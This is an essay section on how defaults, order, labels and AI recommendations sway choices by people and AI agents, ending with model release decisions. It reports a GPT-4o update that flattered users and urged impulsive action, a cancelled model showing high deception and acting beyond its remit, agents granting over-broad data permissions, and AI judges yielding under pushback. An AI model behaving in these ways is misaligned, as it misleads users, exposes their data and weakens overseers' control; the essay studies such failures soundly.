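A default is the option that takes effect if the chooser does nothing. When an American company began enrolling new employees in its retirement plan automatically and let them opt out, participation rose from 49% to 86% (cited in Frey and Ethayarajh, *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, 2026). Those figures compare people hired before and after the change. Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein ran a randomised test in *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), asking 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. 42% agreed when they had to opt in, 82% stayed in when they had to opt out, and 79% agreed when they had to answer without a default. Their comparison of European countries is more famous but is weaker evidence, because the countries differ in more than their defaults.

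*When and why defaults influence decisions*, a meta-analysis of 58 studies, found that defaults have a stronger effect when people see them as advice from whoever set them or as the status quo. When an AI system ranks 1,000 alternatives and preselects one plan, that default looks a lot like advice.

The earlier worked example can show roughly how much a default lowers the value of the chosen plan. A manager whose judgement correlated 0.5 with what the score missed got a plan worth 2.41 standard deviations above the pool's average, while a random pick from the menu was worth 2.04. Suppose that 37% of the time she accepts a plan just because its box is already ticked, an effect as large as the change in retirement enrolment, and that she otherwise judges as usual. If the assistant ticks a plan at random, she averages 0.63 × 2.41 + 0.37 × 2.04 = 2.27, the same as if the assistant had given her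 the top-scored plan with no choice. If the assistant ticks the top-scored plan, her average falls by only about 0.05 from 2.41.

Order matters most when people skim. *It's Good to Be First* (Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues, 2017) studied a weekly email that lists new economics papers for more than 23,000 subscribers in an effectively random order. The first paper on the list was about 30% more likely to attract views, downloads and citations over the next two years. The last paper also benefited somewhat.

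Order may matter less when the menu is shorter and people read it properly. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, had 30 people each make 50 choices between two similar products from an online shop. The product that people viewed first gained 4 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Other experiments with two options have found much larger effects, sometimes favouring the later option.

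### Decoys, menu length and labels

A decoy is an option that few people want but that makes another option look better. In *Predictably Irrational* (2008), Dan Ariely describes offering students subscriptions to *The Economist*. Of 100 students who could choose between web access for $59 and print with web access for $125, 32 chose the more expensive subscription. Another 100 students could also choose print alone for $125. Nobody chose it, but 84 chose print with web access.

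The clinic's assistant could do the same by adding a plan to hire the nurse for fewer hours at the same cost. But Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) found in *The Limits of Attraction* that the decoy effect mostly disappeared when people saw pictures of the options or tried them, instead of comparing numbers in a table. A decoy written as a page of prose might therefore have little effect.

The evidence on menu length has weakened in a similar way. In *When Choice Is Demotivating* (2000), Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a supermarket tasting table with either 24 jams or 6. The larger display attracted more shoppers, but only 3% of those who stopped bought jam, compared with 30% at the smaller one. In *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (2010), Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd pooled 50 experiments and found an average effect of nearly zero, with wide variation between experiments.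 Whether eight plans would keep the manager from choosing probably depends on how hard they are to compare.

In some trials, Cherep and colleagues also added a label beneath one of the two products, such as "This product is a best seller!" or a statement that it was the top pick of Wirecutter, a product-review site. On average, a label made people 9.9 percentage points more likely to choose the product. Most of this effect seems to have come from the Wirecutter label, so it matters whose recommendation a label reports.

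### The dispute over the size of the effects

The largest effects in this literature are a poor guide to what a typical nudge does. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) pooled more than 200 studies with over two million participants. After a correction to the paper, the average effect was 0.43 standard deviations, enough to raise the share of people choosing an option from half to about two thirds. Defaults had the largest effect of any technique, at 0.62 in the original version of the paper. Mertens and colleagues also estimated that about 15% of nudges backfire.

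They found signs of publication bias, the tendency for studies that find an effect to be published more often, but they thought it moderate. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data with a method that averages over several statistical models of this bias, and they thought it severe.

| Kind of nudge | Uncorrected effect | Corrected effect | Corrected, using each study's most precise result |
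|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Information, such as clearer descriptions or comparisons with other people | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Structure, such as defaults or the range of options | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

For all nudges together, the data were about equally likely with or without an average effect, so they don't settle whether one exists, and the title is easy to misread on this point. The evidence against an average effect was strong for information nudges and moderate for assistance. For structural nudges it was inconclusive, with an interval from 0 to 0.43, and the most precise results favoured an effect by about three to one. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion about the overall average in a letter titled *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*.

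In September 2026, Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* challenged these corrections, pointing out that both reanalyses assume true effects follow a symmetric bell curve. In the published data, 91% of estimates are positive, and most of those are small. A symmetric curve centred near zero can fit these data only if researchers also obtained a great many negative results and left them unpublished. But the data would look the same if most nudges helped slightly, a few helped a lot, and hardly any backfired.

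Using a method that does not assume a bell curve, Replication Index estimates an average of 0.37 among the positive results, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.60. This estimate excludes nudges that backfired, so it cannot predict what a new nudge would do. The criticism of the symmetry assumption is still sound, so nobody can determine the true average from these studies.

The research blog Data Colada argued that the average, original or corrected, may not be worth knowing. In one study in the collection, people served larger portions in a cafeteria ate more, an effect of 3.08 standard deviations. The figure was so high partly because everyone who finished the dish got the same score, which shrank the standard deviation. Replication Index puts the effect on calories over the whole meal at about 0.80 standard deviations.

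Later syntheses have not ended the dispute. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review, reports that Hu and colleagues (2025) combined 14 meta-analyses and found an average effect size of 0.27, which fell to almost exactly zero after they adjusted for small studies reporting larger effects. The estimated effect was again larger for structural nudges than for information nudges (0.40 against 0.23), but the difference was not reliable. The review also reports that trials by two government nudge units moved behaviour by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 for trials published in academic journals. The government trials mostly used letters and reminders, and the comparison left out defaults.

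Defaults therefore have the best support, though even the typical size of their effect is uncertain. Labels that appeal to popularity have weaker support. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* (2025) covered 89 studies of messages about what other people do and found no effect on health behaviour after correcting for publication bias.

*Emotion Beyond Bias* also cites a finding that telling people about a nudge does not weaken it, so telling the manager that the assistant ticked a plan in advance may not protect her. But it cites another finding that nudges work better when people already wanted the option, so ticking a plan she dislikes should be less likely to sway her.

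### Recommendations from an AI

Unlike a decoy or a place at the top of the list, an AI's recommendation can carry information. The manager does better if she gives the filter's score some weight, so moving towards a recommendation isn't a mistake unless she follows bad recommendations as readily as good ones.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane and Boussioux, 2025) reports a field experiment with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social innovations. In the experiment, 228 people, 72 of them experts, screened 48 entries to a global health competition and made 3,002 pass-or-fail decisions. Some worked alone, some saw a recommendation from GPT-4, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

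In an earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), people with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry. On criteria that called for personal judgement, they followed recommendations 12 percentage points more often when these came with a rationale. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) reports that bare recommendations improved decision quality compared with people working alone, but recommendations with rationales did not. It suggests leaving rationales out of screening tasks until someone finds a way to include them that keeps people examining the entries.

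People who screen many entries quickly seem to use an explanation as a reason to agree, which conflicts with a common view of oversight that an explanation gives them something to check. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect in a laboratory study of moral dilemmas. Participants heard recorded answers that they believed came from an AI, and on most dilemmas the answers went against common moral opinion. Answers with a sentence or two of reasoning swayed people clearly more than answers without reasoning, and nearly as much as a unanimous group of six people did.

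When a recommendation is biased, people can adopt the bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), University of Washington researchers asked 528 people to choose three of five job applicants to interview, across 16 occupations. Four applicants were equally qualified, two of them white and two Asian, Black or Hispanic, and the fifth was unqualified. Without AI advice, or with neutral advice, people chose white and non-white applicants at about the same rate. When the simulated AI favoured one race, their choices shifted towards that race, whichever it was. When the bias was severe, they followed the recommendations about 90% of the time.

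The qualified applicants were equally good, so following the AI did not make any single shortlist worse. A person checking one shortlist would have found three acceptable people, and the harm appeared only across many shortlists. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand reduced the bias by only 13%.

Recommendations can also change how much evidence people demand. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme connected some of the words in each set. A control group got no help. Three groups saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, presented alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group got "hypothesis-driven" help, which included the tools and the evidence but no recommendation.

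Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. To see how people reached their answers, Benk and Miller separated the ability to tell real themes from false ones, d′, from the amount of evidence people require before saying yes, c:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F) and c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of real themes that people accept, F is the share of false themes they accept, and Z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A lower c means people accept themes more readily.

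| Type of help | Change in c compared with no help |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools for exploring alternatives | −0.21 |
| Evidence and tools, no recommendation | −0.09, not statistically significant |

For someone whose ability to tell real themes from false ones (d′) is 1.5, an invented figure, lowering the threshold for accepting a theme (c) from the baseline of 1.16 to 0.82 raises the share of real themes she accepts from 34% to 47%. It also roughly doubles the share of false themes she accepts, from 2.8% to 5.8%. People who knew more about the task were better at telling themes apart, but their thresholds were no different.

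Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias. People without help were very cautious, and the recommendations moved them closer to neutral, so whether the shift does harm depends on the task. It could be an improvement in a word puzzle, but a lower bar for approval would be harmful in a manager whose job is to stop the occasional disastrous plan. Hypothesis-driven help produced no clear shift but took longer, averaging 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 for a bare recommendation.

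### When an AI agent reads the menu

The manager may never read the menu, because people increasingly have AI agents shop, book and click through forms for them. Presentation affects agents too. Cherep and colleagues ran their shopping test on 17 language models as well as on people. The table shows the change in the chance of choosing a product, in percentage points.

| Chooser | Viewed first | With an added label | With an added label, when ratings and prices were equal |
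|---|---|---|---|
| People | +4.0 | +9.9 | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +88.8 | +0.5 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −35.4 | +0.7 | −5.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +5.2 | +1.4 | +9.7 |
| GPT-5 | +16.7 | +13.4 | +53.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | +37.2 | +55.9 |
| GPT-4o | −10.0 | +30.7 | +62.1 |

GPT-4.1 Nano took the first product almost regardless of what it was, so for that model whoever orders the menu makes the choice. Labels had less uniform effects. On the product pairs that people also saw, labels moved eight of the models more than they moved people and nine of them less, so the paper's claim that agents are more susceptible than people on every dimension is too strong. Labels had the largest effects when the two products had the same rating and price, a version of the test that no human participant took. Following a trusted reviewer is a reasonable way to choose between products that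 are otherwise equal.

The models also responded strongly to their instructions. When Cherep and colleagues told six of them that the user doesn't trust expert recommendations, the labels had almost no effect, but when told that the user values such recommendations highly, the models followed the labels almost every time. An agent may therefore be easier to protect than a person, provided the user thinks of the right instruction.

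These were models from 2024 and 2025 choosing between products in an online shop. In *Visual Authority Drift*, a study from late 2026, Wang, Luo and colleagues examined a choice with higher stakes, how much access to a user's data to give an app. They built permission screens for tasks involving photos, files, locations and purchases. Each screen offered the narrowest permission that the task needed, a broader one, and refusal. The researchers kept the options the same but changed which one was highlighted or selected in advance.

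When a screen both preselected and highlighted the broad permission, three agents finished 98–100% of their tasks but chose the right permission only 12–40% of the time. On neutral screens, the two agents built on Alibaba's Qwen models chose correctly 72% and 82% of the time. Preselection reduced correct choices at least as much as highlighting did, which fits the evidence on how defaults affect people. The user would probably not notice a wrong choice, since the task was done and the only difference was how much of their data the app could reach.

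When the broad option was preselected, telling the agents to grant only the minimum raised one Qwen agent's correct choices from 38% to 74%, but the other's only from 12% to 20%. A more elaborate defence raised correct choices to 96–100%, with almost no loss in finished tasks. In this defence, the agent copied out the options as text, and a second instance of the model judged them without seeing the screen. If the two disagreed, both reconsidered.

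Sellers may already be adapting their listings to language models. Frey and Ethayarajh examined more than six million product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace, and measured how well a listing's text predicts whether a language model would select the product. After ChatGPT's release, the text became more informative by 0.143 bits, over 40% of the largest possible increase. A test with human readers found little or no change. The data are observational and do not show that sellers intended this, since they could have been copying listings that sold well.

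## What people miss in pre-screened options

The clinic manager can ignore the ticked box, read all four plans in full, and still overlook something important. With more time or more knowledge of the field, she would catch some of what she misses. Even experts often miss other things, either because they don't think to look or because the information doesn't exist yet.

### Options that are not on the list

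In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice omissions. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. Theirs covered the reasons a car might not start, and its seven branches included the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system and "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 cases of a car failing to start and estimated how many belonged under each branch.

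College students who saw the full tree put a total of about 39 of the 100 cases under three branches (the starting system, the ignition and vandalism) and 8 under "all other problems". A second group saw a tree without those three branches. If they had allowed for the missing causes, they would have put about 47 cases under "all other problems". They put 14 there and spread the rest over the branches they could see.

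Experienced mechanics did better, but their figure for "all other problems" still rose only about half as much as it should have. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later comparison of experts and laypeople, also found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased but did not fully adjust for the missing branches.

Psychologists have proposed several explanations, and Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. People may find it harder to think of causes they can't see. They may file a missing cause under a remaining branch, for example by counting a faulty starter as a battery problem. Or they may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything that matters. Refiling is the least worrying, because people who refile a cause have not forgotten it. Misplaced trust is a particular risk with an AI's menu,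 since a manager who knows that the assistant considered 1,000 plans has some reason to assume that it covered everything.

Omissions were also easier to notice in the fault tree than in the clinic's menu. The branch called "all other problems" reminded people that the list might be incomplete, and the mechanics already knew the missing causes. The manager's menu has no such reminder, and she may never have heard of the missing plans.

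### The screening that produced the list

The manager may know that the assistant dropped 996 plans and still reason as if the four on her screen were typical. Psychologists call this *selection neglect*, which means failing to allow for how someone chose the evidence. Suppose 20 clinics have hired a nurse to sort phone calls, and the average change in waiting times was zero, with a standard deviation of five minutes across clinics. If the assistant supports its plan with the three best results, they will show an average saving of about seven minutes. Each result is accurate, but the manager will draw the wrong conclusion unless she asks about the other 17 clinics.

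The economist Benjamin Enke studied this error in *What You See Is All There Is* (2020). Participants had to estimate an unknown number from several clues, but they saw only a selection that tended to agree with their first guess. They knew how the selection worked, so they could have roughly inferred the hidden clues, but many simply averaged the clues they saw. Further tests suggested that many participants never thought of the hidden clues, and that this happened more often when the problem was more complicated. A hint to think about the hidden clues improved their estimates.

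Jonathan Koehler and Molly Mercer found a similar error outside the laboratory in *Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements* (2009). Investment companies mostly advertise their best-performing funds, and the median advertised fund ranked at the 79th percentile or higher. In experiments, both investors and financial professionals treated the advertised returns as if nobody had selected them, unless the advertisement made the selection obvious by stating it plainly.

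A similar statement above the clinic's menu, such as "4 of 1,000 plans, ranked by predicted waiting time", might therefore help by giving the manager a reason to discount the scores. But unlike Enke's participants, who could use the selection rule to work out what they were missing, the manager cannot tell from such a line what the other 996 plans contain.

### Flaws that appear when someone carries out the idea

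Even an expert who reads a proposal closely may be unable to see its flaws. The best evidence comes from two linked studies of research ideas. The first, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), compared ideas from 49 researchers who work on language technology with ideas from an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All the ideas were about new ways of prompting language models.

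The AI system worked much like the clinic's assistant. For each of seven topics, it generated 4,000 short ideas, only about 200 of them distinct, and ranked them by comparing pairs. One set of AI ideas came from the top of this ranking. Si chose a second set by hand, picking the best of the system's ideas, and 17 of those 49 were also in the first set. An AI model rewrote all the proposals in one style, and 79 researchers scored them from 1 to 10 without knowing where they came from.

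| Average score | Human ideas | AI ideas, ranked by AI | AI ideas, picked by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

Having a person choose among the AI ideas raised their overall score by about half a point. This is encouraging, but the gain is slightly less than two standard errors, so it may be partly luck. Si could also choose from the whole pool, which is closer to full inspection than to picking one plan from four.

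The reviewers who gave these scores barely agreed with one another. Si and colleagues repeatedly split the reviewers into two halves, used one half's scores to find the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, and checked whether the other half's scores sorted those ideas the same way. They did 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 71.9% for finished papers submitted to a major AI conference. The reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their excitement scores (0.85) and hardly at all with their feasibility scores (0.10).

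The AI ranker had the problem described earlier of being accurate in general but not within a menu. It told accepted conference papers from rejected ones 71.4% of the time, but on the study's own ideas it matched the reviewers only 53.3% of the time.

In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from the first study, 19 by people and 24 by the AI system. They assigned the ideas at random within each researcher's preferred topics. Each researcher spent about 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper, which reviewers again scored without knowing whose idea it was.

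| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly further than scores for the human ideas on every measure. The AI ideas also ended with lower scores, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance.

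The reviewers' comments suggest why the scores fell. Those who read only a proposal often assumed that the method would work, and one admitted that this was "pretty hard to predict". Those who saw the results noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable measures and heavy computing requirements, which the earlier reviewers had hardly mentioned. Some of the AI ideas had also benefited from plans that were too expensive to carry out. A reviewer praised one plan to have native speakers of several languages judge the outputs, but the researcher who carried out the project used an automatic judge instead. In all, researchers replaced human evaluation with automatic evaluation for six AI ideas and no human ones, and leaving those six out did not change the result.

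Luck probably explains part of the fall. The 24 AI ideas first averaged 6.0 for expected effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 for AI ideas in the first study. The 19 human ideas first averaged 4.8, compared with 5.1 for human ideas in that study. If those differences were noise, new reviewers would have scored the two groups about 0.75 points closer together even if nobody had carried out the ideas. That would still leave about 1.1 points of the 1.83-point difference between the two falls unexplained.

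The correlation between the early and later scores matters more to someone choosing from a menu. Si and colleagues found that it was mostly weak, and moderately negative for the excitement of AI ideas, so picking the best-looking of four proposals gains little. A more careful reader might have noticed the missing comparisons, but couldn't have learned from reading whether a method worked before anyone had tried it.

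Both studies covered only prompting research and used a model from 2024. *IdeaTaste* (2026) tested six newer models, which wrote more than 90,000 proposals from the research literature up to 2025. Experts compared some of these proposals with 2026 papers from the same fields, without knowing which were written by AI. The AI proposals trailed the papers least in presentation and most in expected success. These experts did notice a difference in promise, although the human work had the advantage of already being published. Good presentation is therefore weak evidence that an AI's plan will work, even when nobody has trained the system to mislead its evaluators.

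### How far experts agree

A clinic cannot carry out every plan to see which works, so it might ask several experts instead. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well experts agree on menus of this kind. For each of 45 questions, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 80 proposals for AI safety research, and a series of filters cut them to three. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. For each menu, four of them scored the proposals alone, then discussed them in pairs and revised their scores.

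The table shows how often researchers from different pairs preferred the same proposal.

| Confidence of the first researcher | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not raise agreement overall. It may have made strong confidence a better predictor of agreement, but the rise from 59% to 68% is based on only about 70 comparisons at each stage and could be chance. The researchers were usually not strongly confident, and in those cases their preferences were a weak guide to what their colleagues preferred.

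To build a test for AI models, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence and after discussion. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers would choose the higher-scored proposal in 77% of these pairs. The best AI model they tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose it in 60%, and the others did no better than chance.

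The 77% figure is too optimistic for choices from a menu. It comes from the pairs with the widest gaps in score, and a good filter leaves few of those. Only 18 of the 92 pairs compare two proposals from the same menu, while the rest compare answers to different questions. One researcher also supplied 38 of the 92 labels.

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions to find out why people disagreed. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 6% both found it confusing. More time or clearer writing should fix most of these. In 9% one researcher did not know about earlier work, which is a gap in expertise. In 23% they expected different facts to be true, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases, and often only an experiment could settle that. In 21% they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently, which neither more time nor more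 expertise would resolve.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes for five menus, or six minutes per proposal, plus 12 minutes per menu for discussion. Fable 5 scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest, but most other models gained little from extra thinking. More time would presumably help people too, at least with misreadings. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the study cannot show whether the experts' favourites were any good.

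### Failing to recognise one's own choice

The manager may not notice if a different plan later replaces the one she chose. Psychologists call this effect *choice blindness*. In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to pick the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many explained in detail why they preferred a face they had rejected.

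In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the experiment with the task that produces training data for reward models. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After four of the comparisons, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen and asked them to explain why it was better. People reported 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants reported none.

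AI raters compared each explanation with the two answers, and Wu's checks corrected some of their classifications.

| What the explanation matched | Number of swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The participant reported the swap | 18 | 9% |
| The answer the participant had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The answer that replaced it | 42 | 21% |
| Neither, because it was too vague | 71 | 35.5% |

In one of the 42 cases where the explanation matched the replacement, a participant had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The replacement wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". But in about a third of the swaps, people described what they had liked about their original choice, apparently without checking their description against the page. The 91% figure therefore shows how rarely people object but overstates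 how often they lose track of what they preferred.

The design also made the swaps easy to miss. The replacement appeared on a later page, unlabeled and without the other answer beside it. The answers were at most 500 characters long, and participants had no personal stake in them. A manager who has spent an hour on four plans would probably notice if evening opening hours had replaced the nurse plan, but she might miss a one-clause change in the final version of the nurse plan. Taking longer may not be enough to prevent this, since the explanations people wrote after missing a swap were about as long as their ordinary ones and took about as much time. Keeping the original choice on the screen would let her compare the two versions.

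Wu then simulated how much harm mistaken labels could do to a filter that learns from people's choices, by randomly swapping some of the labels in 160,800 existing comparisons and training reward models on the result. For the smaller of two models, accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were swapped and by 4.5 points when 30% were. The average gap between the scores of better and worse answers shrank faster. For the smaller model, it halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong, and for the larger model, when about 33% were.

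Wu concludes that the usual accuracy check barely detects the damage from swapped labels. That is true when 10% of the labels are swapped, but less so at 30%, where accuracy falls by 4.5 points. Swapping half the labels removes all the information in them and lowers accuracy by 17.4 points, so a 4.5-point loss is about a quarter of what the model had learned. A smaller gap between scores does no harm in itself, because best-of-n uses only the ranking. Which pairs were swapped mattered more than either figure suggests. Swapping the 30% that were the closest calls nearly destroyed what the model learned, while swapping the clearest 30% left most of it intact. People are also most likely to be unsure about close calls, and a well-filtered menu consists largely of them.

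A filter that has learned nothing useful can still appear to work. When half of a filter's training labels were wrong, its scores for the answers it selected kept rising as the pool grew from 1 answer to 64, but a reward model trained on the original labels scored those answers no higher than random picks. The filter tended to put longer answers first.

The experiment does not show how many labels in real training data are wrong, because participants clicked on their preferred answer before the swap. A system that stored the click would have stored the right label.

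AI models used as judges have a different weakness. Wu told 15 models that they had chosen the answer they had rejected, and nine of them almost always corrected the error. But when the experimenter argued for the other answer and asked them to reconsider, the models usually gave in, with a median rate of 91% among the 13 that took this test as intended.

### Judgements that change from one occasion to the next

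Everything so far assumes that the manager has a preference and might lose sight of it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of the ratings people give AI outputs do not reflect a stable preference. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or made up an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind.

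PRISM, one of two datasets Ghafouri and colleagues used, includes people who scored the same exchange more than once. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. They judged that the person had no real preference in 25 of these cases. One participant rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another 14 cases, people seemed to have formed a preference on the spot. Someone rated a neutral answer about whether a celebrity was a good role model at 87 and at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. These counts cover only the inconsistent cases, so they do not show that most ratings reflect no real preference.

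The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful requests to an AI are. Ghafouri and colleagues report that 36% of the scores people gave to similar requests differed by at least 15 points, but some of those requests differed in meaning and deserved different scores. Requests that meant the same thing in different words are a fairer test, and 17% of their scores differed by more than 30 points. In the most extreme case, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it.

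These inconsistencies do not average out. More consistent people rated requests as 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the least consistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to vary and will look consistent without having thought harder, so consistency alone doesn't show that a rater is right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering people this way would produce a better reward model.

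The inconsistencies also appeared among people who passed attention checks, so carelessness alone does not explain them. Age, politics, personality and similar traits explained very little of the variation, so a developer could not solve the problem by recruiting people with different traits.

Unstable ratings also limit how accurate a chooser can be. Suppose the manager rates the same plans on two occasions, and r is the correlation between the two sets of ratings. If her errors on the two occasions are independent, the correlation between her ratings and true value cannot exceed √r. With r = 0.5 the limit is 0.71. If she rates the plans on k separate occasions and uses the average, r becomes

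kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Averaging her ratings over four occasions would raise r from 0.5 to 0.8, and the limit on her accuracy from 0.71 to 0.89. Rating the plans again on another day therefore helps if she has a real preference and her ratings vary around it. If she has no view, r is zero, and she learns no more from the average of a hundred ratings than from the first one.

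## Choosing among trained models

AI companies also choose from a menu when they release a model, and their choice affects far more people than a clinic manager's does. The candidates are versions of the model that were trained differently. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a developer typically ends up with several finalists that perform about equally well overall but excel at different tasks, and has to compromise between them.

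### How a candidate reaches release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updated the models in ChatGPT. Engineers tested many small changes to the training process separately, then combined them into one model. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals scored the model's answers on whether they were correct, helpful and safe, and whether users liked them. The company chose the signals and how much weight to give each.

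The combined model then had to pass several checks.

| Check | What it covered in early 2025 |
|---|---|
| Offline tests | Fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, conversation and personality |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health |
| Expert testing | Experienced staff talked to the model and judged how it behaved |
| A/B test | A small number of users tried the model, and the company compared their ratings, preferences and usage |

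People therefore made decisions at the start, when they chose what to reward, and at the end, when they judged the finished model. But their final choice was only between the new model and the one already in service, so they had a veto over a single proposal, with a good fallback if they rejected it.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for the most severe risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The company's leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

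### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users had passed these checks. It combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI came to believe that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

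Testing each change separately can miss such a problem even if the effects just add up. Suppose five changes each make flattering answers 2 percentage points more common, and the tests can only detect increases of 5 points or more. All five changes pass, but a model with all five gives flattering answers 10 points more often.

The offline tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Faced with favourable results and the testers' doubts, OpenAI chose to launch the update rather than hold it back, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call."

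The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was a weaker check than it appeared because it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the training had just begun to reward. A model that had learned to win approval by agreeing with people would do well in both the training and the test, whether or not its advice was good. The expert testers' unease was valuable because they were judging something else.

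That value is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI does not report how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out well. If they often do, blocking every update that makes testers uneasy would stop many good ones. But the previous model was still available, so a short delay to investigate would have done little harm.

OpenAI promised to treat deception, hallucination (making things up), unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try models early, and explain known limitations when it announced updates.

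### Release decisions since then

Before the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI had used its tests for deception mostly to track progress rather than to block launches. In September 2026, however, deception contributed to the company's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned October debut, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. The cancellation is better evidence of change than the promises were, because the company gave up a model it had planned to ship.

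Some decisions have also moved to earlier stages. On the day of the cancellation, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes separate precautions for research, internal use and public release. During research, the company keeps models in restricted environments. For internal use, it tests their alignment and monitors their behaviour closely. A veto at release comes too late to prevent harm that a model does inside the company.

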